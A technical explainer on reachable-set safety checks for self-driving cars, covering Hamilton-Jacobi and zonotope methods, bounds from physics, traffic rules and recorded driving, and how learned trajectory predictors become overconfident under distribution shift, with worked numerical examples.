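# Reachable-set safety checks for self-driving cars when the motion predictor meets unfamiliar traffic

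## What is a forward reachable set, and why does a self-driving car need one?

In control theory, the forward reachable set of a moving system is all the states it could be in at a given future time, given its current state and stated limits on how it can move. A self-driving car can compute these sets for the road users around it, such as a van waiting to turn, a cyclist at the junction, or a car in the next lane. If the car's planned path stays clear of all the sets, it will not collide with those road users as long as they move within the stated limits. If the path enters one of the sets, the car has to brake or plan again.

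The size of a reachable set depends on the limits assumed for other road users' motion. Loose limits produce sets that cover most of the road, and a car that avoids them hardly moves. Much recent work therefore takes the limits from a trajectory predictor, a model that has learned from recorded traffic how people usually drive. This makes the sets much smaller, but they are then only as reliable as the model, and the traffic the car meets may not resemble the recordings.

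### From sensors to a plan

Most self-driving software works as a chain of four steps. Perception turns camera, radar and LiDAR (laser range-finding) readings into a list of nearby road users with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each of them will go. Planning rejects paths that would lead to a collision and picks one of the rest, and control converts that path into steering and braking. Newer "end-to-end" systems replace the chain with one neural network that runs from sensor data to a planned path, with no intermediate step that an engineer can inspect. *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason to put a separate safety check on the finished plan.

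A predictor's main input is the recent track of each road user, usually as x and y coordinates, sometimes with heading and speed. Many predictors also use raw sensor data, or a detailed map of lanes, crossings and stop signs within 50 to 100 metres of the car. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) runs its tests on a common dataset in which the predictor receives five seconds of history and has to forecast the next five.

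One past allows several futures. A car in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either, as Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, so the output has to be a probability distribution and not a single line. Many predictors return a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions with one for each manoeuvre, or mode:

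p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, S₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, S_K), with π₁ + … + π_K = 1

Here μ_k is the centre of mode k, S_k is its spread and π_k is its probability. For the car at the junction, one mode might be centred 30 metres straight ahead with probability 0.7, and another around the corner to the left with probability 0.3. A single bell curve fitted to both would have its centre between the two roads, where cars don't drive. Some predictors give a distribution over positions, while others give one over the controls (acceleration and steering), and the positions then follow from the laws of motion.

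### The set, the tube and the check

Write x(t) for the state of another car at time step t: its position, heading and speed. The driver applies controls u(t), and disturbances w(t), such as a slope or an error in the model, act on the car as well. A motion model f gives the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Let U be the controls that the analysis allows and W the disturbances. The forward reachable set F(t) then grows step by step from the present state:

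F(0) = {x(0)}, and F(t+1) = { f(x, u, w) : x in F(t), u in U, w in W }

The forward reachable tube is the union of F(0), F(1) and so on up to a horizon T, so it holds every state the other car could pass through by then. In practice, the calculation starts from a small region because the self-driving car measures its neighbours with some error. Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, simulate a small-scale vehicle and start from a box that extends 7 centimetres either side of the measured position and 0.1 m/s either side of the measured speed.

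The plan check is simple geometry. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) project the tube onto positions, keeping each point (x, y) that appears in it with any speed or heading. They then enlarge this region by a collision radius of 1.5 metres in every direction, because cars have a length and a width but the motion model tracks a single point. Finally, they test whether the planned path enters the enlarged region within the next three seconds. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) uses vehicle outlines instead of a radius, and passes a plan only if the area the car may occupy does not overlap any area another vehicle may occupy.

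A check that uses reachable sets compares the car's position at each moment with the region the other vehicle could occupy at that moment. A check that uses a tube ignores timing, so it also flags a plan to drive through a spot the other vehicle must already have left. Sometimes a planner needs less information than either provides. Das and Ornik compute only how far another vehicle can advance toward the robot, which for a single direction takes about a third of the time needed to compute the full set.

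A passed check guarantees no collision only as long as other road users stay within U and W. *SanDRA (2025)* uses reachable sets to check driving decisions made by a large language model, and its guarantee likewise covers only road users who act consistently with the assumed traffic rules and motion models. Choosing U is therefore the main safety decision in the method.

### A worked example

A car is travelling in a straight line at 10 m/s. Its driver may brake or accelerate at up to 4 m/s² but does not reverse. Under full braking, the car stops after 2.5 seconds, having covered 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres. Under full acceleration, it covers 10 × 3 + ½ × 4 × 3² = 48 metres in three seconds. If a predictor puts the acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s², the same formula gives a distance of 25.5 to 34.5 metres over those three seconds.

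| Acceleration allowed | Reachable set at 3 s | Enlarged by 1.5 m | Tube from 0 to 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4 m/s² either way | 12.5 to 48 m | 11 to 49.5 m | 0 to 48 m |
| up to 1 m/s² either way | 25.5 to 34.5 m | 24 to 36 m | 0 to 34.5 m |

The wide set is 35.5 metres long and the narrow one is 9 metres. The wide set measures only 4 metres after one second and 16 metres after two, because the effect of a constant acceleration on position grows with the square of time. This is one reason such checks extend only a few seconds ahead.

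Suppose the self-driving car plans to cross the other car's lane three seconds from now, at a point 42 metres ahead of the other car's current position. The wide set contains that point, so a check using it flags the plan. If the other driver holds a steady speed, the other car will have travelled 30 metres by then, 12 metres short of the crossing, and the alarm will have been false. The narrow set ends at 36 metres even after enlargement, so a check using it passes the plan. If the other driver accelerates at 2.7 m/s², which is well within what a car can do, both cars will reach the crossing point at the same time.

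Repeating the check helps, but the warning still comes late. The car recomputes the sets as new measurements arrive, and each time the other car is further along and faster than forecast. If the predictor keeps allowing only 1 m/s² of acceleration, the narrow set first reaches the crossing point about 1.3 seconds before impact, while the wide set already included it three seconds before impact. Missing a danger often means losing braking distance, and at city speeds a 1.7-second delay loses a lot of it.

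Always using the wide set would make a self-driving car too cautious. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a car standing at a red light. A set that allows every physically possible control includes the car driving into the junction at any moment, so a self-driving car that avoided the whole set could never use its own green light. A predictor with the traffic light among its inputs all but excludes that possibility. But people do run red lights, turn from the wrong lane and ignore stop signs, as Abdel Madjid and colleagues note, and a set narrowed by such a prediction leaves out the driver who runs the light.

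Two rates measure these failures. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe plans that the check fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of safe plans that it flags. Widening a set can only lower the false negative rate and can only raise the false positive rate, so a designer who adjusts only the width trades one against the other. Lowering both requires a set with a better shape, wide where drivers actually go and narrow elsewhere, which is the reason to use a predictor.

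The false negative rate is measured over unsafe plans and the false positive rate over safe ones, which matters when comparing them. If 10 out of 10,000 plans are unsafe, a check with a false negative rate of 10 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent catches 9 of the 10 but also raises about 500 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in fifty is real, so a car can often brake unnecessarily even when the false positive rate looks small.

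Coverage, the share of cases in which the true future falls inside the set, is a related but different measure. If the other driver in the example brakes and ends up at 20 metres, the narrow set misses the true motion, but the miss is harmless for a plan that crosses at 42 metres.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictor was trained on and the data it receives in use. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, measured its effect on about 45,000 recorded scenes. They kept one kind of scene out of the training data, trained four widely used predictors on the rest, and compared the error in predicted end position on familiar and held-out scenes. When they instead split the scenes at random, the two errors differed by at most slightly more than 1 per cent. When they held out unfamiliar road layouts, the error rose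 by 8 to 37 per cent, depending on the predictor.

Those held-out layouts were easy, mostly long straight corridors with few crossings. A simpler model that used neither the map nor the other traffic did about 5 per cent better on them than on the layouts it had trained on, though it was still much less accurate than the other four models. This suggests that the extra error came from unfamiliarity rather than difficulty.

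Models can memorise locations, so they may do worse in a new place. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes in a standard driving benchmark are within 4 metres of a training scene. When they retrained three sensor-based models on data that shared almost no locations with the test, the models lost 3.4 to 6.1 points on a 100-point driving score. Two models trained without any data from Pittsburgh lost about 11 points there. These are end-to-end models that plan the car's own path, so the result applies to motion predictors only by analogy, but a predictor that reads a map could memorise locations in a similar way.

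A new place can be a small shift for some models. Poh and colleagues also tested a baseline without sensors, which plans only from the car's own motion and so cannot recognise where it is. It lost only 1.5 points at the unseen locations and 3.3 in Pittsburgh.

Nakamura and Bansal searched a driving dataset for under-represented behaviour and picked out one driver who makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane and another who drives past a stop sign. The predictor they used, Trajectron++, got both wrong at first. It forecast that the car making the U-turn would stay at rest or creep forward. *SAIL (2026)* describes a similar bias toward common behaviour when cars change speed abruptly. The models it compares tend to forecast the usual smooth braking and respond late to the real change.

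**An unfamiliar type of road user.** Cars dominate most driving datasets. *Driving, Fast or Slow? (2026)* adds a rule-based correction to learned predictors and finds the largest improvements for buses, cyclists and pedestrians, with hardly any net change for cars. This fits the simple explanation that the predictors were trained on too few examples of non-car road users, but the evidence is indirect because the improvements don't measure how wrong the predictors were before the correction.

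*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses the term endogenous distribution shift for a change in traffic that the car's own behaviour causes. For example, engineers might record traffic around a car that ignores prediction errors, and use the recordings to work out how much extra distance the car should keep. Once the car keeps that distance, its neighbours respond, perhaps by pulling into the larger gaps, so the margin is based on traffic that no longer exists. A safety check built on reachable sets can cause this kind of shift simply by making the car more cautious.

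Recorded data has a related weakness even before the car goes on the road. The recordings show how other drivers reacted to what the recording car did. *Beyond Policy Support (2026)* points out that a new plan may look ordinary on its own and still fit badly with those reactions, which it calls interaction distribution shift.

It also matters whether only the mix of situations changes or whether the link between situation and outcome changes too. *When Predictions Shape Reality (2026)* uses the standard terms covariate shift for the first and concept shift for the second. A route with more buses than before is a covariate shift if bus drivers behave as they always did, and old recordings can still help predict them. If local drivers learn that the self-driving car always yields and start pushing into gaps they used to leave, that is a concept shift, and old recordings of those drivers are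 misleading.

### Why a predictor can be confident and wrong

Training adjusts a predictor until it gives high probability to the recorded futures in the training data, but leaves its output for other scenes largely unconstrained. The network learns to compute the spread of each mode in the same way as the centre, so it also produces a spread for an unfamiliar scene, and nothing in ordinary training forces that spread to be wide. The weights of the modes must also add up to one, so the mixture cannot put any weight on the possibility that none of its modes is right.

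Normal distributions make the problem worse because their tails shrink so fast. If the predictor in the worked example forecasts an acceleration of zero with a standard deviation of a third of a m/s², the bound of 1 m/s² covers three standard deviations. The driver who accelerates at 2.7 m/s² is then about eight standard deviations from the forecast. The distribution gives an acceleration at least that far from the forecast a probability of roughly 1 in 10¹⁵, yet drivers often accelerate that hard when pulling away from traffic lights.

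Cues that usually help a model can also mislead it. In Nakamura and Bansal's stop-sign case, the cars around the offending driver stayed behind the line. Trajectron++ uses the motion of neighbouring vehicles as an input, and cars at a stop line mostly do what their neighbours do, so it predicted that this car would stay put too. Poh and colleagues found that another model had memorised locations from its training data. At those locations, it drew the stretches of road hidden from its sensors almost as accurately as the visible ones (an overlap with the true map of 0.654 against 0.659, where 1 is perfect). When it was trained without them, it still produced a map of the hidden road, but the overlap fell to 0.480.

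A motion predictor can be overconfident even without a shift in traffic. Chakraborty and colleagues drew sets meant to hold 99 per cent of the predicted probability, but in the city where the predictor was trained, the sets contained the true position only 55 per cent of the time.

A predictor's average accuracy is a poor warning of these problems. *Measuring What Matters (2025)* finds only a weak relationship between a predictor's average position error and how well a car drives with it. When Navarro and colleagues held out the scenes that posed the most danger to the car, the four predictors' end-position error rose by 8 to 21 per cent, while the share of scenes in which a forecast ran into another road user's actual path rose by 21 to 45 per cent.

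## How is the set computed from assumed limits on other drivers?

An engineer can compute a reachable set without a predictor, using a motion model, the control bounds U and the other car's measured state. Unfamiliar traffic therefore cannot make the set overconfident in the way it misleads a learned model. But most ways of choosing U rely on assumptions about how people drive, and these can be wrong in a new place or for a new kind of road user.

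The car in the worked example moved along a straight line, so two sums gave the ends of its set. A car that steers needs a more general method. The two main ones are Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which solves a differential equation over all possible states, and set propagation, which carries a simple geometric shape forward one time step at a time.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

This method describes a set by a function that is negative inside the set, zero on its edge and positive outside. Let ℓ(x) be such a function for the region where the other car is now, for example the distance to the region's edge with a minus sign inside. The value function V(x, t) is the lowest ℓ among all the states from which an allowed control could bring the car to x in exactly t seconds. If V(x, t) is zero or less, at least one of those states lies in the present region, so the car can reach x. The forward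 reachable set is therefore the zero sub-level set of V:

F(t) = { x : V(x, t) ≤ 0 }

At time zero V equals ℓ, and from then on it follows the equation

∂V/∂t + max ∇V · f(x, u, w) = 0, with the maximum over u in U and w in W

Here f gives the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V is the slope of V. The maximum picks out the control and disturbance that push the edge of the set outward fastest. For the car on a straight line, with position s, speed v and at most 4 m/s² of acceleration or braking, the equation becomes

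∂V/∂t + v ∂V/∂s + 4 |∂V/∂v| = 0

Because of the absolute value, only full acceleration and full braking determine the edge of the set, so the worked example needed just those two cases.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), explains that the approach works for any nonlinear motion model and can represent sets of any shape. Its weakness is that it needs a lot of memory, because standard solvers store V at every point of a grid and each extra state variable multiplies the number of points. With 100 points per variable, a car described by x, y, heading and speed needs 100 million values, or 0.8 gigabytes at eight bytes each. A fifth variable raises this to 80 gigabytes and a sixth to 8 terabytes. Halving the resolution brings six variables down to 125 gigabytes, so six is about the limit for grid solvers.

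Modeling two cars with four variables each takes eight variables, although describing one car relative to the other reduces them to five. Bansal and colleagues describe a method that splits some systems into smaller parts, which made it possible to compute sets for a quadrotor model with ten variables. *DeepReach* (2020) replaces the grid with a neural network, whose approximation error needs a separate bound.

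### Set propagation

Set propagation avoids the grid by keeping to shapes that a computer can store in a few numbers. One of the most common is the zonotope, which Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define by a centre c and a list of vectors called generators:

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p : every α between −1 and 1 }

If the motion model is linear, x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t), each step multiplies the centre and all the generators by the matrix A, which moves the whole set forward. It then adds the centres of the control and disturbance sets to the new centre and appends their generators to the list.

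In the earlier example of the car at 10 m/s, let each step last one second, with constant acceleration within the step. An acceleration of 4 m/s² adds 2 metres and 4 m/s in a second, so each step appends the generator (2, 4). The next step turns that generator into (6, 4), because the extra speed carries the car another 4 metres.

| Time | Centre (m, m/s) | Generators | Positions in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
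| 0 s | (0, 10) | none | 0 m |
| 1 s | (10, 10) | (2, 4) | 8 to 12 m |
| 2 s | (20, 10) | (6, 4), (2, 4) | 12 to 28 m |
| 3 s | (30, 10) | (10, 4), (6, 4), (2, 4) | 12 to 48 m |

The exact set at three seconds began at 12.5 metres, because a braking car stops there. The linear model lets the car roll backwards after stopping, so the zonotope includes an extra half metre that the car cannot reach. A set half a metre too short could allow a collision, but the extra half metre can only cause a false alarm, because a plan that avoids the larger region also avoids everything inside it.

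At every step, the computed set must contain every state the system could be in, even if it also contains some states the system could not reach. *Transformer-Accelerated Interpolated Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Zhang, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) proves by induction that its own method meets this requirement. If the current set contains every state the system could be in now, and the step covers every allowed control and disturbance, then the next set contains every state the system could be in at the next step. Such an over-approximation is usually the best available result, because for many kinds of system no algorithm can determine in finite time whether a given state is reachable.

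The method is fast for linear models. In *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs*, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss computed zonotopes in up to 100 dimensions within a few seconds. The number of generators grows with every step, so programs periodically merge them into fewer, slightly larger ones. Steering is harder to handle because it makes the motion nonlinear. The true set is then curved, and a zonotope, which has flat sides and no hollows, must be larger than the set to cover it.

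*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) reduces overestimation by computing several crude sets and taking their overlap. One set is a disc centred on the point the car would reach at constant velocity. If the car can accelerate by at most a in any direction, the disc's radius after t seconds is ½at². At the paper's default of 8 m/s², the radius is 4 metres after one second and 36 metres after three. A second set follows the lanes and respects a top speed. A car that obeys both sets of limits must be in the overlap.

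Collisions can also happen between time steps. In *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, Althoff and Magdici therefore compute the region a car could occupy at any moment in an interval, and recommend starting with half-second intervals. If the plan overlaps such a region, they split the interval in two and check again, since the overlap may result only from the interval being too long.

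### Forward sets, backward sets and the horizon

A forward reachable set describes only the other car's possible motion and leaves out how the self-driving car could respond, such as by braking when the car in front brakes. A backward reachable set includes those responses. Its calculation starts from a collision and works back in time to find all the situations from which the self-driving car could not be sure of avoiding it.

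For this purpose the state x describes both cars, and ℓ(x) is the distance between them less the collision radius. The self-driving car chooses a control u to keep the distance large, and the other driver, as the worst case, chooses a control d to make it small:

V(x, t) = max over u, min over d, of the smallest ℓ between time t and the horizon T

*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) sets out the equation that V satisfies, known as a variational inequality:

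min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, t), ℓ(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

H(x, t) = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

The first term propagates V backward in time. The second stops V from rising above the present distance, so a collision counts even if the cars have separated again by time T. The backward reachable tube is the set of states with V(x, 0) ≤ 0. The self-driving car always has a safe response outside the tube, given by the control that attains the maximum in H. Bansal and colleagues let the other driver see the self-driving car's current control before choosing, so the result holds against any driver who stays within the bounds.

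Forward and backward sets can require very different gaps between cars. In one example, a self-driving car follows another car, both at 10 m/s, and both can brake at 4 m/s². The self-driving car plans to hold its speed for three seconds, which takes it 30 metres. The forward set of the car in front includes an immediate emergency stop, which takes 12.5 metres, so the plan passes only if the gap is more than 17.5 metres. A five-second plan needs more than 37.5 metres. However, a car that starts braking half a second after the one in front closes the gap by only 5 metres. A backward set computed with that half-second delay therefore requires only a 5-metre gap, however long the planning period.

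Checks that use forward sets become more cautious as the horizon lengthens, because the sets keep growing and the check assumes the car will carry out its plan whatever happens. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) reports that Volvo's City Safety system dealt with the growth by looking only 500 milliseconds ahead and working only below 35 miles per hour. The system computed its own car's reachable set and looked for obstacles inside it, and at higher speeds the set became too large to be useful.

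Althoff and Magdici deal with the second problem by verifying only the first part of the intended path, together with a fail-safe manoeuvre that follows it, such as a full stop. In the example, half a second at steady speed followed by full braking needs a gap of 5 metres, the same as the backward set. If the next check fails, the car carries out the manoeuvre it has already verified. Ordinary predictions guide the longer plan, such as overtaking, but the car commits to each part only after that part passes a check. *SanDRA* also falls back on a fail-safe path when none of the language model's proposed actions passes.

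Backward sets also have practical drawbacks. The joint state is larger, so engineers usually solve the game in advance and store the result. *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for one pair of vehicles and has the car look up each neighbour separately. The stored values hold for only one choice of control bounds, so assuming wider bounds for the neighbours requires another set of values computed in advance. Pairwise results also don't cover every case with several neighbours, since the control that avoids one car may steer into another. The controller in *DualShield* can relax its safety constraints, at a heavy penalty, so that it still has an action to take in extreme situations.

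### Physical limits and traffic rules

Physics looks like the safest source for U. The force that tyres can transmit limits braking, acceleration and cornering together, and engine power limits acceleration at higher speeds. Koschi and Althoff assume that a motor vehicle can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² below 7 m/s and reduce this limit in inverse proportion to speed above that, so a car at 14 m/s can accelerate at no more than 4 m/s².

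With these limits alone, the set would fill most of a junction within three seconds. Koschi and Althoff therefore add rules taken from the international convention on road traffic. They assume that vehicles do not reverse, leave the road or enter lanes meant for oncoming traffic. They also assume that vehicles give way where they should, do not cut in too closely, and exceed the speed limit by no more than 20 per cent. A user can switch each rule on or off.

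Assuming that others obey the traffic rules makes the sets small enough to drive with, but a passed check then guarantees only that the self-driving car will not cause a collision as long as others drive legally. Koschi and Althoff call this legal safety and argue that it is better than no guarantee. Because the guarantee is about fault, a car that passes the check can still collide with someone who runs a red light.

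When the software detects a road user breaking a rule, it drops or loosens that rule for that road user, and the set grows. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a prediction tool from the same research group, also works this way. The weakness is that the set grows only after the violation. A driver about to run a red light breaks no rule until the car crosses the line, so the set leaves out the junction until then. After that, Koschi and Althoff rely on fail-safe manoeuvres, and on reducing the severity of a crash if one has become unavoidable.

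In tests in March 2019, a BMW ran the method on four drives along a 17-kilometre route near Munich. The software made about 90,800 predictions for motor vehicles, 15,700 for pedestrians and 4,800 for cyclists, and recorded how often it had to loosen a limit.

| Limit | Default | Share of predictions in which it was too tight |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle acceleration | 8 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Vehicle speed | 1.2 × speed limit | 0.21% |
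| Vehicle stays in permitted lanes | yes | 2.27% |
| Pedestrian acceleration | 1 m/s² | 6.91% |
| Pedestrian speed | 2 m/s | 5.83% |
| Cyclist acceleration | 3.5 m/s² | 0.59% |
| Cyclist stays in mapped lanes | yes | 31.07% |

Most of these cases came from measurement errors or gaps in the map, and only some from real misbehaviour. The figure for cyclists probably reflects gaps in the map more than how cyclists ride, since the software had no lane on record for some of them. The pedestrian limits are not physical limits, because 2 m/s is a brisk walk and anyone running exceeds it.

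The drives also showed how much the method depends on its rules. When the planner was run on the recordings afterwards, it found no safe path in a few situations. The map lacked right-of-way information, so the prediction allowed an oncoming car to cut across the lane.

A shift in driving style hardly affects physical limits, but a new type of road user can exceed them. For example, an electric scooter that the car classifies as a pedestrian can exceed the limits assumed for pedestrians. Limits based on traffic rules and lanes fail in places where local practice departs from the law, such as a street where everyone uses the oncoming lane to pass delivery vans, or where roadworks have moved the lanes since they were surveyed.

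### Assumptions about reasonable driving

Between what a car can do and what the law permits lies what a careful driver would expect. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which a team at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns such expectations into minimum distances. For one car following another, the distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

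or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time of the rear car, which may accelerate at up to a until it responds. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. The formula has the same logic as a backward set, with a fixed response in place of the best one. With both cars at 10 m/s, a response time of half a second, no acceleration and 4 m/s² for both brakes, it gives the 5 metres of the earlier example.

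Raising b_max, the front car's assumed maximum braking, from 4 to 8 m/s² increases the required following distance from 5 to 11.25 metres. Braking at 8 m/s² is physically possible, so setting b_max at 4 is a decision that a driver need not expect it.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, is an attempt to make such decisions openly. It lists the assumptions a safety model should make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard a leading car may brake or how long a driver takes to respond. It does not specify numerical values for these assumptions, so two manufacturers can both follow it and compute sets of different sizes.

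What counts as foreseeable can change with the traffic. Automatic emergency braking systems often brake harder than people do, so as more cars have them, a b_max based on human drivers will more often be too low. This concept shift is too slow to detect in any single drive.

### Bounds fitted to recorded driving

Bounds can also come from measurement. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues take recorded trajectories that start from the same position and look for the smallest region that contains a chosen share of them. An optimisation program can reject trajectories as outliers, and minimises the area between the upper and lower edges of the rest. In one example with drivers keeping to their lane, it could reject up to 10 per cent. The researchers first sort the data by situation and by the driver's condition, such as attentive or texting, because the method assumes a single type of behaviour in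 each group.

The method was tested on artificial data from known distributions. For a normal distribution, it reproduced the region within one standard deviation well but was less accurate at two, where data are sparse. A safety check depends on that outer region because the drivers who cause trouble are rarely typical.

*Data-driven reachability analysis for human-in-the-loop systems* (2017) stays closer to classical reachability. It tunes the disturbance bounds on driving data, then uses the Hamilton-Jacobi method to compute forward sets from them. In a lane-change example, the resulting set had an accuracy above 85 per cent and a risk below 25 per cent. If accuracy means how often the set contains the real motion, up to 15 per cent of lane changes may fall outside it. That would be a weak basis for a guarantee, though it might be enough for a driver-assistance system that intervenes occasionally.

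Fitted bounds are the most exposed to distribution shift, because even a covariate shift, such as a change in the mix of drivers, is enough to invalidate them. If a car uses bounds fitted to attentive drivers and then meets many who are texting, its reachable sets will be too small. Learned predictors have much the same weakness, but fitted bounds are easier to inspect because they consist of only a few numbers.

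Recent work also derives the motion model from data. Zhang, Niazi and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation*, compute reachable sets from every model that fits the recorded inputs and states, and discard models as new data rule them out. They still assume a bound on the disturbances, and their examples are numerical systems without traffic. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) reports tests on a car-like robot that compare the coverage of held-out data with the target at three confidence levels. Methods that need recorded inputs suit the self-driving car's own motion better than that of other vehicles, because the car can log its own steering and throttle but can only observe how other vehicles move.

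### What a worst-case set still depends on

A worst-case set allows every physically possible control, so no error in a predictor can shrink it. It can still miss the true motion if the measured state is wrong. Suppose the car in the zonotope example may be up to half a metre from its measured position and up to half a metre per second off its measured speed. Adding both errors to the starting set widens the result at three seconds from 12–48 metres to 10–50 metres, mostly because of the speed error. If the sensor's real error is larger than assumed, the car can leave the set even though the driver does nothing unusual. The Munich drives almost certainly contain a large measurement error, since the highest recorded vehicle acceleration was above 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

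A road user whom the sensors miss has no set, so Koschi and Althoff place imaginary road users, or phantoms, at the edge of the car's field of view and allow them any legal speed. In one simulated junction with a sensor range of 33 metres, this added three vehicles, two cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. Phantoms make the car cautious at every blind corner, often unnecessarily. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) uses previous frames to remove some of them. It keeps a hidden vehicle only if the vehicle could have reached its position without crossing the area visible in those frames.

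The set also depends on the motion model. Koschi and Althoff exclude the area inside a vehicle's tightest turning circle, which is correct while the tyres grip. But a car that skids on ice or is hit from the side can slide into that area. Ice also lengthens the self-driving car's own stopping distance, so a fail-safe manoeuvre planned for a dry road may not end where planned.

Engineers look for such errors by conformance checking, which Althoff and colleagues describe as testing whether the model's sets contain every recorded behaviour of the real system. Earlier versions of Koschi and Althoff's method passed this test on all 1,074 recorded vehicles and 400 pedestrians. For vehicles, that result is still statistically compatible with a true miss rate of about three in a thousand, and it applies only to traffic like that in the recordings.

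## How is a reachable set drawn from a learned predictor?

A trajectory predictor returns a probability distribution that gives almost every future a nonzero probability. A plan check needs a region with a definite edge, so engineers have to decide which futures to leave out. They can limit the predicted acceleration and steering to a bounded range, then use that range as the control bounds U in an ordinary reachability calculation. Alternatively, they can trim the predicted positions directly, which doesn't require a motion model.

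### From predicted controls to control bounds

If a predictor forecasts only positions, the first step in the control-based method is to work out which controls would produce them. In *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2020) use a predictor that gives a position and a speed every 0.1 seconds. The change in speed gives the acceleration, and the change in heading gives the turn rate. They sort about 4,300 pairs of acceleration and turn rate, from a T-junction and a roundabout, into six driving modes: braking, steady driving, accelerating, turning left, turning right and circling a roundabout. The control bounds for a mode are the smallest rectangle that contains all its pairs.

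On the road, the car classifies each new prediction and loads the reachable set for that mode. If the predicted controls lie outside every rectangle, it loads a worst-case set instead. This protects against unusual predictions, but not against ordinary predictions for drivers who do something unusual. For example, if the predictor forecasts steady driving for someone who is about to make a U-turn, the car loads the narrow bounds for steady driving.

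Li and colleagues use backward tubes, which take hours to compute, so they compute one for each mode in advance and store it in the car. In five of six simulated encounters between two cars, the self-driving car strayed 15 to 37 per cent less from its planned path, on average, than with worst-case bounds. In the sixth it strayed further, because the safety controller steered it to the kerb and it could not get back to its path. The other car always drove exactly as predicted, so the results show the benefit of narrower bounds only when the prediction is right.

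Nakamura and Bansal start from a normal distribution over the controls, so they only have to truncate it. For each control they keep the range from μ − δ to μ + δ, where μ is the predicted mean and δ is chosen so that the range contains a fraction γ of the probability. They also cap acceleration at 10 m/s² and turn rate at 2 rad/s.

The choice of γ greatly affects the size of the set, because reachability ignores probabilities inside the range and lets the driver hold the most extreme control for the whole horizon. Suppose the predictor forecasts that the car at 10 m/s will hold its speed, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² in its acceleration. Nakamura and Bansal set γ to 0.075, which keeps the middle 7.5 per cent of a normal distribution, or 0.094 standard deviations either side of the mean. The set is then 0.85 metres long after three seconds. Chakraborty and colleagues built a comparison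 method that keeps three standard deviations either side, which gives a set 27 metres long from the same forecast.

Nakamura and Bansal chose their value so that the tubes resembled those produced by random sampling from the predictor. They use the model confidence β to widen the range when a driver departs from the forecast.

*Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (Muthali, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that estimates control bounds without assuming a normal distribution. The system compares recently observed controls with its predictions and learns how large the error tends to be for a given level of reported uncertainty. If û is the predicted control, and e₁ and e₂ are the estimated lower and upper limits of the error, the bounds run from û + e₁ to û + e₂. A calibration step then widens them. The bounds can differ from one half-second step of the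 reachability calculation to the next.

Muthali and colleagues want the three nearest road users all to stay inside their sets 95 per cent of the time. Each one must then stay inside 98.3 per cent of the time, provided that drivers react only to what has already happened. But if the bounds contain a road user's control input 98.3 per cent of the time at each of six steps, and misses are independent, they contain all six inputs only about 90 per cent of the time. The position may still stay inside the set, because reaching its edge takes extreme inputs at all six steps, and a single input outside the bounds rarely moves a car past that edge.

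A planner can also choose from several sets. In *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, Shih (2019) turned the predicted probabilities of a few possible actions into several ranges of controls, each wider than the last. In tests with eight people steering simulated vehicles, the resulting nested sets captured the vehicles' paths with probabilities from 0.75 to 1.

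### When a probability distribution gives the classical set

Chakraborty and colleagues take the position route with a method called FORCE-OPT. It builds on a theorem linking the reachable set F(t) of control theory to probability. Suppose a driver picks controls at random from U while disturbances arise at random from W. Running every combination through the motion model f gives a distribution over the car's state at time t, called the push-forward distribution. By the theorem, the smallest-volume set holding all of this probability is the same as F(t), except possibly for parts with no volume, such as a boundary line.

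In the proof, any part of the smallest set that has volume must have positive probability, because otherwise removing it would give a smaller set that still held all the probability. Some allowed controls must therefore lead there, so it belongs to F(t). Conversely, any part of F(t) that has volume is reached by a range of control sequences with positive probability, so the smallest set must include it.

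The theorem requires a continuously differentiable motion model. The distributions over controls and disturbances must have a density and cover all of U and W. Most importantly, the distribution must be the one that actually generates the driver's behaviour, which a learned predictor only estimates.

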